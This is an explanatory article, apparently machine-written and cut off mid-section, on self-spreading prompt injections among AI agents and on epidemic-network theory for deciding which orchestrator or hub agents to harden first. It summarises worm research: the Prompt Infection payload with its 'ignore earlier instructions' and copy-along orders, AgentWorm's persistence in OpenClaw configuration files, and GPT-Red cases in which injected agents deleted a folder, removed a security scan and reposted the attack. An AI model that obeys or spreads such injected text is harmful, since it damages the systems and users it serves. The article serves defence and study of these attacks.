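# Protecting hub and orchestrator agents first to contain self-spreading prompts

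## What is prompt contagion, and what does it mean to immunize an agent?

Prompt contagion is the spread of a malicious instruction through a population of AI agents that read and act on one another's messages. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads inputs, decides what to do and acts through tools or messages. An attacker can hide an instruction in something an agent reads and include an order to pass the same text along. If the agent obeys, the next agent to read its output receives the same instruction and may pass it on too. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have worked on a similar principle since the 1980s, but this newer kind of worm consists of ordinary sentences.

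When a few members of a population have far more connections than the rest, protecting those few can stop an epidemic, while protecting the same number at random does little. This result from network science, the study of systems of connected parts, looks useful against self-spreading prompts. In many systems of AI agents, an obvious candidate for protection is the orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents (the workers) and combines their results. Whether protecting orchestrators and other well-connected agents first would be worthwhile depends on how these prompts spread, how agent networks are structured and how good the protection is.

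### From injection to contagion

A language model receives commands and data together in one stretch of text, the context window. This holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the contents of web pages and messages from other agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An injection is direct when it comes from the user, and indirect when it is inside material that the agent receives through a tool, such as an email, a web page or a file. Contagion relies on indirect injection, because the output of other agents is also material of this kind.

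OpenAI published a small example in September 2026, which the Chinese trade-news item *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) retells. A user asks an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session for Thursday at five. The email contains hidden requests to reply only in Spanish and to quote the entire email at the end of the reply, supposedly so that the scheduling system can index the thread. The assistant does both. Its reply now contains the same two requests, and if another AI assistant handles that reply, the thread may stay in Spanish for good.

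A self-replicating prompt is text that instructs an agent to copy it to a place where another agent will look, such as a message, a shared file, a code comment or a memory store. The copied text, or payload, includes all the instructions for the agent that reads it. If another agent reads the copy and obeys, the cycle starts again. A failure at any step ends that line of transmission. The agent may ignore the instruction, garble the copy, or make a perfect copy in a file that nobody opens.

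### What happened in tests

Researchers had built such a prompt by 2024. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract of their paper on Morris II, a worm that made AI email assistants send spam and leak personal data. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that work together on one task. Its attack text had four parts: an order to ignore earlier instructions, a list of tasks for agents according to their roles and tools, a running note where each compromised agent could record data, and an order to pass the whole text to the next agent.

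Lee and Tiwari hid this text in emails, PDFs and web pages, then had a line of agents process them. A document reader came first, followed by a strategist, a summarizer, an editor and a writer. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long superseded. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection without the copying order often failed to get past the second agent, while the self-replicating version could compromise every agent in the line. But copying also made the attack harder to carry out. Data theft required at least three compromised agents with different roles, and when all agents shared the full message history, the plain injection did better than the self-replicating one by about 8% on average in lines of more than three agents.

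In their second experiment, which looks more like an epidemic, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o. One agent started out infected, and each turn random pairs of agents held a short conversation. The prompt reached everyone in the town of 10 by turn 4.7 on average. In the town of 50 it took about 11 turns, a little more than twice as long for five times the population. The number of infected agents rose almost exponentially, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

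This worked only because the attack manipulated the importance score of memories so that agents kept recalling the prompt. Each agent recalled just three memories at a time, which the software chose by importance, relevance and recency. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero.

In *AgentWorm*, a paper first released under the name ClawWorm, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model access to its owner's files, command line, browser and messaging accounts. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. They counted an agent as infected only if it met three conditions. The payload had to be in the agent's core configuration file, which OpenClaw loads into the system prompt at every start; it had to run at each start; and the agent had to send the complete payload to its peers during ordinary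 conversation, with no further help from the attacker.

The payload could travel as a link to a web page, as a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's community marketplace, or as text pasted into a chat. Zhang and colleagues tested each route with three harmful tasks and five language models, running 2,250 trials, an average of 50 for each combination. The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those that used the add-on. In separate experiments, the worm passed along chains of up to five agents. The chains weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. A link avoids this problem because every agent fetches the same page. These experiments all ran on an isolated network. After some adaptation, the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, an independently written framework.

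OpenAI's evidence comes from newer models but covers less of the cycle. The company uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find injections that work on its models, then trains the models to resist them. In June 2026, while preparing GPT-5.6, it gave an attacker of this type the extra goal of making the victim repeat the injection where others could read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes the results, which OpenAI disclosed on September 25. A fake system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A fake note about its own earlier work led another agent to remove a security scan from a build script. In a third case, a series of Slack messages drew the agent away from its task step by step until it reposted the injection.

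According to CBINEWS, a GPT-Red-style model found the email and file attacks, against a victim that shared its small base model, GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found the Slack attack, also against GPT-5.5. Headlines credited GPT-Red with all of these attacks. All the tools were simulated. Cross adds a limit that matters more for contagion, which is that in each published example one agent copies the injection but no second agent picks it up. OpenAI has therefore shown that its recent models could obey an injection and copy it, but AgentWorm is better evidence of spread along a whole chain of agents.

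### Agents as a graph

Deciding which agents to protect first requires a map of which agents can infect which others. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second agent reads what the first one writes. The pattern of arrows is the system's topology. A node's degree is the number of its connections. Its in-degree is the number of agents it reads from, any of which could pass it a payload, and its out-degree is the number of agents that read from it, any of which it could pass a payload to. A hub is a node whose degree is far above average.

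If ten workers communicate only with an orchestrator, the orchestrator has ten arrows coming in and ten going out, while each worker has one of each. The average across the eleven agents is below two in either direction, so the orchestrator is a hub, and anything that travels from one worker to another has to pass through it. By contrast, if 30 agents all read everything in one group chat, the map has 870 arrows and no hub.

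Small changes to the links between agents can matter as much as changes to the agents themselves. In Lee and Tiwari's test of agents arranged in a line, when each agent saw only part of the history from its predecessors, a single agent that failed to pass on the prompt protected all the agents after it. When all agents shared the full history, later agents could read the infected messages directly, so the prompt reached them even if an earlier agent hadn't passed it on. With the same models, the self-replicating attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only partial histories.

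### Two models of an epidemic

Most of the theory about protecting hubs comes from two simple models. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, every node is either infected or open to infection. An infected node infects each of its neighbours at one fixed rate and recovers at another, after which it can catch the infection again. In the susceptible-infected-removed (SIR) model, a node that recovers can no longer catch or transmit the infection.

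Clearing an agent's conversation is SIS-style recovery, because the same message would work on the agent again. Permanently fixing the weakness would be SIR-style recovery. A payload can also interfere with recovery. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs into a configuration file so that it would survive a restart.

The reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infected node causes when every other node is still susceptible. An infection can grow if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. If the 63% success rate from AgentWorm held for every transmission attempt, a chain in which each agent reaches only one other would have a reproduction number of 0.63, and a payload would survive five hops about one time in ten. If each infected agent reached three others, the number would rise to almost 1.9, enough for an outbreak. The defender would then have to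 push the success rate below a third to bring the reproduction number back under one.

The epidemic threshold expresses this idea as a property of the network. It is the spreading rate below which an infection dies out, where the spreading rate is the rate of infection along a connection divided by the rate of recovery. If every node has about *k* connections, the threshold is roughly 1/*k*, so an infection that would die out in a sparse population can persist in a densely connected one. The case for protecting hubs starts from the fact that this formula does not fit networks that have them.

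Lee and Tiwari's town behaved as though the memory trick had pushed the prompt past a threshold. The agents met in the same way with and without the trick, but with it they kept recalling the prompt for longer, which amounts to a slower recovery. Two settings are not enough to locate the threshold, but they suggest that forgetting protects a population of agents and that an attacker who knows this will target the agents' memory.

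### What hardening consists of, and what it costs

Hardening is any measure that makes an agent less likely to adopt a payload or pass it on. The measure with the least overhead is a warning in the system prompt, such as an instruction never to follow instructions found in documents. It adds a few words to every request and almost no delay. But the warning is only text, and the agent may follow the attacker's text instead. Lee and Tiwari tested a similar defence, a tag marking each message as written by another agent. Neither the tag nor the existing defences they tested stopped the infection alone, but combining the tag with those defences worked well.

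An input filter is a separate program, often a second language model, that inspects each message before the agent sees it. The operator pays for every inspection, though nearly all messages are harmless, and the agent has to wait for each one. A task that passes through ten agents is delayed ten times. Filters also block some legitimate messages. One of the controls Cross lists is a stricter filter that admits only messages in a fixed format, such as a form with set fields. This greatly limits what an attacker can send, but it also removes much of the free-form communication that makes language-model agents useful to each other.

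Most of the work of making a model more resistant falls to its developer. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. *GPT-Red* (2026), the technical paper, reports that robustness improved when the company scaled up the attacker's search, the training and the range of practice environments together. People running agents would have fewer models to choose from, and a system that uses cheap models for its many workers would have to give some of them up. A capable model also has a drawback as a host. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, GPT-4o recognized and ignored injections more often than GPT-3.5 did, but when an injection succeeded, GPT-4o copied the text more accurately.

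The remaining option is to limit what an agent can do once it has been fooled. OpenAI compares a support agent with a human employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer limits the damage a successful lie can do. Ways to limit an agent include taking away tools, confining it to a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) and requiring a person to approve mass messages. These measures can be very effective, and OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely. They also reduce usefulness the most, since some work requires changing files or sending messages, and an orchestrator cannot function without sending messages. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public deployments they examined had the controls that would break the infection cycle switched on.

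Because of these drawbacks, operators have to choose which agents to protect first. Without them, every operator would apply all of the hardening everywhere, and the shape of the network would hardly matter. But an operator with a thousand agents might have a budget for only fifty filters, or be able to tolerate a slow approval step in only a few places.

### Hardening is weaker than immunization

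In a network model, immunization makes a node unable to catch or transmit the infection, so a modeler can delete the node and its arrows and study what is left. Hardening an agent is weaker because it leaves the arrows in place and only makes transmission along them less likely. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved.

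Training has narrowed the gap considerably. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks, the kind that matters for contagion, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against another, Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's figure for the later GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% resistance to indirect injection, so roughly 3% of attacks still succeeded. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not measure the chance of a breach in a working system.

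How close a 3% average success rate comes to immunity depends on how the successes are distributed across attacks. If every attack has a 3% chance each time, an agent that meets one payload is fairly safe, but an agent that meets twenty has a 46% chance of falling for at least one, and hubs meet many payloads. If instead three attacks in a hundred nearly always work and the rest never do, those three would spread most, because a payload arriving from a compromised agent has already worked once, and the next agent may well run the same model.

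## Why does protecting the best-connected nodes stop epidemics that random protection does not?

In 2002, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Immunization of complex networks* what share of a network a defender has to immunize to end an SIS epidemic. If all nodes have a similar number of connections, the choice of nodes makes little difference. If the number of connections follows a power law, so that a few nodes have very many, random immunization has to cover almost the whole network, but immunizing the small share of nodes with the most connections is enough.

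Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani were partly motivated by a puzzle about computer viruses, which they describe in a book chapter, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*. Viruses reported between 1996 and 2000 typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software against a new virus usually appeared within days or weeks. Even the persistent ones infected only about one computer in a thousand, or fewer. These facts are hard to reconcile on a network where every computer has a similar number of connections. A virus that survives for a year should be above the epidemic threshold, and above the threshold the share of infected computers (the prevalence) climbs quickly as the spreading rate increases. Every long-lived virus would therefore need a spreading rate that happened to be just above the threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought hubs explained how viruses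 could survive so long at such low prevalence.

### A threshold that depends on the hubs

To replace the simple threshold of 1/*k* with one that allows for hubs, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani sorted nodes into classes by degree and wrote one equation for each class. Let ρₖ be the infected share of the nodes with *k* connections. With the recovery rate set to 1, the spreading rate λ is simply the rate of infection along a connection, and

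dρₖ/dt = −ρₖ + λk(1 − ρₖ)Θ

The first term on the right is recovery, and the second is new infection. The probability that a node is healthy, and so can be infected, is 1 − ρₖ. The node has *k* connections, and Θ is the probability that a given connection leads to an infected node. This is a mean-field equation, meaning it replaces each node's actual neighbours with an average.

The hubs enter through Θ. A connection picked at random is more likely to lead to a node that has many of them. If an orchestrator has ten workers, it is only one agent in eleven, but half of all the connection ends belong to it. In general, if P(k) is the share of nodes with *k* connections and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, a random connection leads to a node of degree *k* with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. So

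Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k)ρₖ

In a lasting epidemic the infected shares stop changing. Setting the first equation to zero gives ρₖ = λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ), so the better connected a node is, the more of the time it spends infected. Substituting this into the formula for Θ leaves a single equation:

Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k) · λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ)

One solution is always Θ = 0, which means no infection. A second solution, with infection present, exists only if the right-hand side rises faster than the left as Θ moves up from zero. The slope of the right-hand side at zero is λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The infection therefore persists only if λ is above the threshold

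λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

The degree is squared because it affects both a node's chance of catching the infection and the number of nodes it can then infect. A node with a hundred connections can catch the infection through any of them and then pass it on through the rest.

Suppose a network has 9,900 nodes with four connections each and 100 hubs with 100 connections each. The average degree is about five, so a calculation based only on that average would put the threshold near 0.2, but the hubs lower it to 0.043. Immunizing 100 nodes at random raises the threshold by 1%. Immunizing the 100 hubs raises it to 0.29, partly because the hubs can no longer spread the infection and partly because every other node loses its connections to them. If λ is 0.25, protecting the 100 hubs ends the epidemic, while a defender choosing nodes at random would have to protect about 8,300 to do the same.

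In a scale-free network, P(k) falls off as a power of *k*, with an exponent γ that is usually between 2 and 3. In that range, the average degree approaches a fixed value as the network grows, but ⟨k²⟩ keeps rising because larger networks have larger hubs. The threshold therefore falls towards zero, and on an infinite network of this kind, any infection can persist, however weakly it spreads.

This also explains how a computer virus can persist while infecting very few computers. On the Barabási-Albert network, the scale-free network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used as their main example, the prevalence is roughly 2exp(−1/mλ) when λ is small, where *m* is the number of connections each new node makes when it joins. With *m* = 3 and λ = 0.05, about 0.25% of computers would be infected.

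### Random immunization leaves the hubs in place

Suppose a defender immunizes a share *g* of the nodes at random. An infected node's attempts to transmit now land on an immune neighbour with probability *g*, and those attempts fail. The effect is the same as reducing the spreading rate from λ to λ(1 − g). Nothing else in the equation changes, since random picks thin out hubs and ordinary nodes in the same proportion. The epidemic ends once λ(1 − g) is below the threshold, so the required share is

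gc = 1 − λc/λ

On a homogeneous network, random immunization works like mass vaccination. If each node has six connections and λ is 0.25, the threshold λc is about 0.167 and immunizing a third of the nodes is enough. On a scale-free network, λc shrinks as the network grows, so the fraction that must be immunized, gc, approaches 1, and in the infinite limit a defender has to immunize every node.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani explain in their chapter that random immunization gives the same weight to hubs, which could infect many others, and to nodes that are fairly safe anyway. The few unprotected hubs are then enough to keep the infection going.

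Random immunization still reduces infections. For a large Barabási-Albert network in which the immune fraction *g* is high, the prevalence formula becomes 2exp(−1/[*m*λ(1 − *g*)]). At λ = 0.25 and *m* = 3, with 80% of the nodes immune, prevalence is about 0.25%. A defender who can tolerate a few infected nodes therefore benefits from random protection, but must protect most of the network, and the remaining infection can spread again if protection lapses.

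### Removing the top of the distribution

Targeted immunization protects nodes in order of degree, starting with the highest. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated its effect for the Barabási-Albert network. A modeler builds this network by adding nodes one at a time and connecting each to *m* existing nodes, favoring those that already have many connections. The resulting degree distribution follows a power law with exponent γ = 3. If degree is treated as continuous, P(k) = 2m²/k³ for k ≥ m, and the average degree is 2*m*.

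Immunizing every node with more than *K* connections covers a share g = (m/K)² of the network and cuts those nodes' connections to everyone else. The immune nodes hold a share m/K, or √g, of all connection ends, so each remaining node loses about that fraction of its neighbours. When g is small, √g is much larger than g. The best-connected 1% of nodes hold 10% of the connection ends, and the top 7% hold about 26%.

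The threshold formula applies to what is left. The epidemic ends when the new ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, calculated after both changes, has fallen to 1/λ. For small *g* this ratio is approximately m ln(K/m), or m ln(1/√g). Setting it equal to 1/λ and solving for *g* gives

gc ≈ exp(−2/mλ)

With targeted immunization, the fraction of nodes that must be protected does not approach 1 as the network grows, as it does with random immunization. It is also extremely small for infections that spread weakly. With *m* = 3 and λ = 0.1, immunizing 0.13% of the nodes would be enough. At λ = 0.25 the fraction is 7%, or every node with more than about eleven connections. At λ = 0.5 it is 26%, or about 40% if the calculation keeps the terms that the approximation drops. Targeting therefore helps most against infections that persist only because of the hubs. A very contagious infection can also spread between ordinary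 nodes, so stopping it requires protecting many of them too.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also considered a compromise, proportional immunization, in which the chance of protecting a node rises with its degree. Suppose the defender immunizes a share 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes with k connections, for every k above 1/λ. Those classes of nodes are then equally exposed, and the infection dies out. On the Barabási-Albert network, this requires immunizing a share (mλ)²/3 of all nodes, or about 19% at λ = 0.25. That is fewer than random immunization needs, but many more than targeting the best-connected nodes does.

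### What the simulations found

To test the theory, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated SIS epidemics on networks of 10,000 to 1,000,000 nodes, with λ fixed at 0.25. They infected half of the susceptible nodes, let the epidemic settle and measured the prevalence. They averaged each result over at least 100 starting configurations on at least ten versions of the network.

The homogeneous case was a Watts-Strogatz network, which starts as a ring of nodes linked to their nearest neighbours, after which connections are redirected at random. This network had an average of six connections per node, with as many redirected as the method allows. The epidemic ended once about 38.5% of the nodes were immune, close to the 36% calculated from the threshold formula. Targeted and random immunization did equally well because the best-connected nodes had only slightly more connections than the rest.

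On a Barabási-Albert network with the same average degree, prevalence fell slowly as more nodes were immunized at random, and on large enough networks the infection persisted even with half the nodes immune. Under targeted immunization, prevalence fell steeply and reached zero with about 16% of nodes immune.

The third test used a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes and 12,362 links, whose degrees followed a power law with γ of about 2.2. Immunizing a random 25% of the nodes cut the prevalence by less than half. Immunizing a very small share of the nodes, chosen because they were the best connected, eliminated lasting epidemics, though Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani don't give the exact share.

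The 16% is more than twice the 7% from the formula, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani do not discuss the gap. The approximation in the last step of the derivation explains little of it, since solving the equation with the dropped terms included gives 8.4%. The 16% may be somewhat off because they estimated it by extending a straight line from the last points on the prevalence curve, but they also plotted runs in which the infection survived with 14% of nodes immune.

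A later simulation gave a result much closer to the formula's. Hu and Tang (2011), in *Immunization for complex network based on the effective degree of vertex*, ran the SIS model on Barabási-Albert networks of 100,000 nodes, with the same average degree, spreading rate and initial share of infected nodes as the 2002 simulation. Their best degree-based strategies ended the epidemic with about 6% of nodes immune. The 2002 figure therefore looks too high, though the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Even if 16% is right, targeting requires protecting far fewer nodes than random protection does.

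### The advantage shrinks in small networks

Real networks are finite, so their hubs have a maximum size and the threshold never quite reaches zero. In a Barabási-Albert network of *N* nodes, the largest hub has about m√N connections. Cutting the power law off there gives ⟨k²⟩ = m² ln N, and the threshold becomes

λc ≈ 2/(m ln N)

Because of the logarithm, the threshold falls slowly as the network grows, and it is still well above zero for networks of modest size. The table shows the consequences for *m* = 3 and λ = 0.25.

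| Nodes | Connections of the largest hub | Epidemic threshold | Share to immunize at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.048 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 0.097 | 61% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.145 | 42% |

The targeted share stays near 7% in all three cases. In a network of a million nodes, targeting hubs therefore means protecting about a twelfth as many nodes as choosing at random. With a hundred nodes, it means protecting only a sixth as many, or seven instead of 42. A homogeneous network with the same size and average degree would require protecting 33, so at this size the hubs make random protection only moderately harder. These figures are rough, especially for a hundred nodes, where an infection may also die out by chance.

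Networks with a lower γ than the Barabási-Albert network have a larger share of large hubs, and the effect appears in them at smaller sizes. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in their chapter that with γ of about 2.5, and the largest hubs capped at somewhere between 100 and 1,000 connections, the threshold is already around a tenth of that of a homogeneous network with the same average degree. A defender's gain from targeting hubs depends on the sizes of the largest hubs as well as on the number of nodes.

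### Hubs and neighbours that reinfect each other

The 2002 derivation treats all nodes of the same degree as interchangeable. This amounts to reconnecting the network at random at every moment while keeping each node's degree fixed. But when connections stay in place, a hub can infect its neighbours, recover, and then catch the infection again from one of them.

A different formula for the SIS threshold uses the network's actual connections, recorded in the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are connected and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ, is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each additional step. In 2003, Wang and colleagues argued that the threshold is 1/Λ. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) derived the consequences for hubs in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*.

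Their key case is a star, in which one hub connects to *k* nodes that have no other connections, as an orchestrator connects to its workers. A route from the hub can go to any of the *k* neighbours, but from each of them it can only go back. Two steps multiply the number of routes by *k*, so one step multiplies it by √k on average, and the threshold is 1/√k. A hub with 100 neighbours can therefore sustain an infection at any spreading rate above 0.1. At a spreading rate of 0.2, their equations predict that the hub is infected about 71% of the time and each neighbour 12.5% of the time.

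In a larger network, such a hub becomes a permanent source of infection for the rest of the network. On any network, Λ is at least the square root of the highest degree. For the Barabási-Albert network with a million nodes, this bound puts the threshold estimate at 0.018 or below, compared with 0.048 from the older degree-class formula. The degree-class formula remains accurate when γ is below 2.5, as on the Internet map.

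Random immunization can leave a hub with enough unprotected neighbours to keep an infection alive. At λ = 0.25, a hub needs only about 16. If a defender immunizes 81% of a million nodes at random and misses a hub with 3,000 connections, that hub still has around 570 unprotected neighbours. Immunizing the hub stops it and its neighbours from reinfecting each other. Random immunization has the same problem in networks that are not scale-free. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated SIS epidemics on networks with γ = 4.5 and found that the infection could persist at ever lower spreading rates as the networks and their largest hubs grew. This contradicts the degree-class formula, which predicts that for γ above 3 the threshold stays fixed as the network grows, so random immunization should work.

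However, the result depends on reinfection. In the SIR model, a hub can catch the infection only once, so it cannot act as a permanent source. When Castellano and Pastor-Satorras ran SIR epidemics on the same kind of network, the threshold stayed near 0.31, the value given by degree-class theory, while the eigenvalue formula gave values between 0.06 and 0.11. An orchestrator can therefore act as a lasting source only if its operator clears its conversation without fixing the weakness, which leaves it open to reinfection.

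Large simulations in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (2012) generally favoured the eigenvalue formula for the SIS threshold, 1/Λ, over the degree-class formula, though it was often off by a constant factor. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, explain why it is only a first estimate. The formula treats the states of neighbours as independent, but a node that has just recovered probably has infected neighbours. Some transmissions therefore have no effect because they reach nodes that are already infected. If every node has three neighbours, the formula puts the threshold at one third. Allowing for correlations between pairs of neighbours raises it to one half, and even that differs noticeably from simulations. The true threshold can be higher than 1/Λ but not lower, so the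 formula can overstate the risk of an epidemic but not understate it.

*Intermittent quarantine suppresses epidemic spreading beyond simple contact reduction* (2026) supports the basic account of hubs and their neighbours. In that study, epidemics on networks with γ above 3 persist through reinfection around individual hubs, with different regions becoming active one after another.

### When hubs connect to hubs, or connections run one way

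The derivation of λc also assumes that a node's degree is unrelated to its neighbours' degrees. Hu and Tang tested networks where this assumption is false. Targeting hubs is less effective when they connect mainly to other hubs, because the network better withstands the loss of a few of them. It is more effective when hubs connect mainly to low-degree nodes, since removing the hubs then disrupts more of the infection's routes. A single orchestrator surrounded by workers is an extreme case of this second pattern, so it favours the defender.

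Another assumption is that infection can travel both ways along every connection, which is often false for agents. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (Müller and Metz, 2025) found that on directed random networks the epidemic threshold depends on the average degree and not on how unequal the degrees are. If that held for agents, hubs would not lower the threshold, and most of the case for protecting them first would disappear.

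A payload reaches an agent in proportion to the agent's in-degree and leaves it in proportion to its out-degree, so the epidemic threshold depends on the average of their product. If agents that read from many others are no more likely than other agents to have many readers, this average is the square of the average degree, and the threshold returns to 1/⟨k⟩. An agent that reads every message to write a log catches many payloads but passes few on, while an agent that publishes to thousands of readers but takes in almost nothing is rarely infected. Orchestrators have both a high in-degree and a high out-degree, so the original result for two-way connections is the better guide for them.

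### When a hub can reach only a few neighbours at a time

In the standard SIS model, an infected hub with a thousand connections can transmit along all of them at once. Yang, Ren and colleagues, in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, questioned whether real hubs can do this. A salesperson may know a thousand people but can phone only a few of them in a day. In their model, every infected node makes the same number of contacts, *A*, with randomly chosen neighbours in each time step.

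A hub with *k* connections now gives each neighbour only A/k contacts per step, which cancels the extra weight that hubs had in Θ. A hub still catches the infection more easily than other nodes, but once infected it spreads no more than they do. Its degree therefore counts once instead of twice, so ⟨k²⟩ drops out and the threshold is 1/A whatever the degrees are. Yang and colleagues found the same threshold in simulations on random, Barabási-Albert and other scale-free networks, with no clear effect of network size.

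Random immunization then works much as it does on a homogeneous network, with a required share of 1 − 1/(Aλ). With *A* = 2 and λ = 0.8, that is 37.5%, and simulations on Barabási-Albert networks of 2,000 nodes gave about 35%. In the standard model, with the same average number of transmissions per infected node, the finite-size formula gives about 67% for a network of this size, so the limit on contacts cuts the required share by nearly half.

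Targeted immunization still needed only about 7% of the nodes on the Barabási-Albert network, a fifth of what random immunization needed, while proportional immunization needed 14%. On random networks, where degrees vary less, targeted immunization needed 23%. Hubs keep some of their importance because so many other nodes contact them. Yang and colleagues observed that the infection reached the hubs first and then spread to nodes of lower degree. An immune hub also absorbs contacts that might otherwise have reached a susceptible node.

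Agent systems can resemble either model. An orchestrator that sends a subtask to every worker in the same step behaves like a hub in the standard model. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, agents met in pairs, so no agent could infect many others in one turn, however many it eventually met. Limiting how many agents each agent can message per step would make a system more like the second case and make random protection more worthwhile. But the limit has to cover every route, including shared files, because an infected agent that writes the payload into a file makes only one contact, while every agent that opens the file reads the payload.

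The calculations so far also assume that protection is perfect and that the defender can count every node's connections, which requires a map of the network.

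## How can the hubs be found without a map of the network?

A defender can find most of the hubs by picking nodes at random and protecting one contact of each node instead of the node itself. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) calls this acquaintance immunization. It requires no map and no count of any node's connections.

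In a team of one orchestrator and 20 workers, where each worker communicates only with the orchestrator, an agent picked at random has a 1 in 21 chance of being the orchestrator. A random contact of that agent has a 20 in 21 chance, because every worker's only contact is the orchestrator. The method fails only when the defender picks the orchestrator first, since its contacts are all workers.

### Why contacts are better connected

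This is an extreme case of the friendship paradox, which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. The cause is the same bias that lowered the epidemic threshold: a random connection tends to lead to a well-connected node. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, review the mathematics. If σ² is the variance of the degrees, the node at the end of a random connection has an average degree of

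⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k⟩ + σ²/⟨k⟩

If k is an agent's number of connections, a contact has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ connections on average, which exceeds the average for all agents, ⟨k⟩, whenever k varies. The epidemic threshold is the inverse of that ratio, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. Contacts are therefore best connected on networks where hubs lower the threshold most, so the method is most useful where prompts can spread most easily.

Acquaintance immunization, however, starts from a random node rather than a random connection. Lee and Jo point out that the two methods can reach nodes with different average numbers of connections. In the team of 21, a node has 1.9 connections on average. The node at the end of a random connection averages 10.5, while a random contact of a random node averages 19.1. The last figure is higher because nearly all randomly picked nodes are workers, which connect only to the hub. Where hubs connect mainly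 to other hubs, a random contact of a random node has the lower average of the two, and acquaintance immunization finds hubs less easily.

### The share that needs protection

Suppose a defender makes *pN* picks in a network of *N* nodes. (The number *p* can exceed 1, because the same node may come up more than once.) Each pick lands on a given node with probability 1/N, and a node with *k* connections names a given contact with probability 1/k. The chance that it never names that contact is

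(1 − 1/Nk)^(Np) ≈ e^(−p/k)

A node's contacts have different degrees, so Cohen and colleagues averaged this over the degrees found at the end of a random connection:

ν = Σ [kP(k)/⟨k⟩] e^(−p/k)

A node with *k* connections stays unprotected only if none of its contacts names it. The probability of this is ν^k, where ν is the probability that a given contact does not name it. If ν is 0.97, a node with four connections stays unprotected 89% of the time, and a node with a hundred connections stays unprotected 5% of the time.

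To find out when the infection stops, Cohen and colleagues treated it as a branching process. The infection enters a node through one connection and can leave through the other *k* − 1. They assumed the worst case, in which it reaches every unprotected contact. The reproduction number falls to one, the break-even point, when

Σ [P(k)k(k − 1)/⟨k⟩] ν^(k−2) e^(−2p/k) = 1

The factor ν^(k−2) is the chance that none of the node's other contacts named it. The factor e^(−2p/k) is the chance that the node named neither the contact that infected it nor the one it infects next, since either answer would have protected a link in the chain. Solving for *p* gives the number of picks, and the share of nodes the defender has to protect is

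fc = 1 − Σ P(k)ν^k

In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, a defender who protects the contacts named by randomly picked nodes has to cover about 25% of the network, whereas one who protects nodes at random has to cover nearly all of it. Simulations with a million nodes agreed with the calculated share. The share is lower still if the defender protects only nodes named by at least two picks, because ordinary nodes are rarely named twice. With an exponent of 2.5, the defender needs about 81 picks per 100 nodes, or about 40 if each picked node names more than one contact.

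Most infections do not pass along every connection. For the SIR model, Cohen and colleagues replaced the 1 on the right-hand side with 1/q, where *q* is the chance that an infected node infects a given contact. If AgentWorm's 63% success rate held for every connection, the right-hand side would be about 1.6, and protecting a smaller share of agents would be enough.

Tests on realistic human networks support the ranking, but the gain varies a lot. Lee and Jo describe simulations based on a French survey of close contacts among about 2,000 people. Without vaccination, the epidemic peaked at 437 infections. With ten people vaccinated each day, the peak was 174 under random choice, 62 under acquaintance immunization and 16 when the best-connected people came first. In simulations on 75 Indian village networks, however, random vaccination cut total infections by about 32%, and vaccinating contacts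 named by other people cut them by only about 11% more.

### Asking for a better contact

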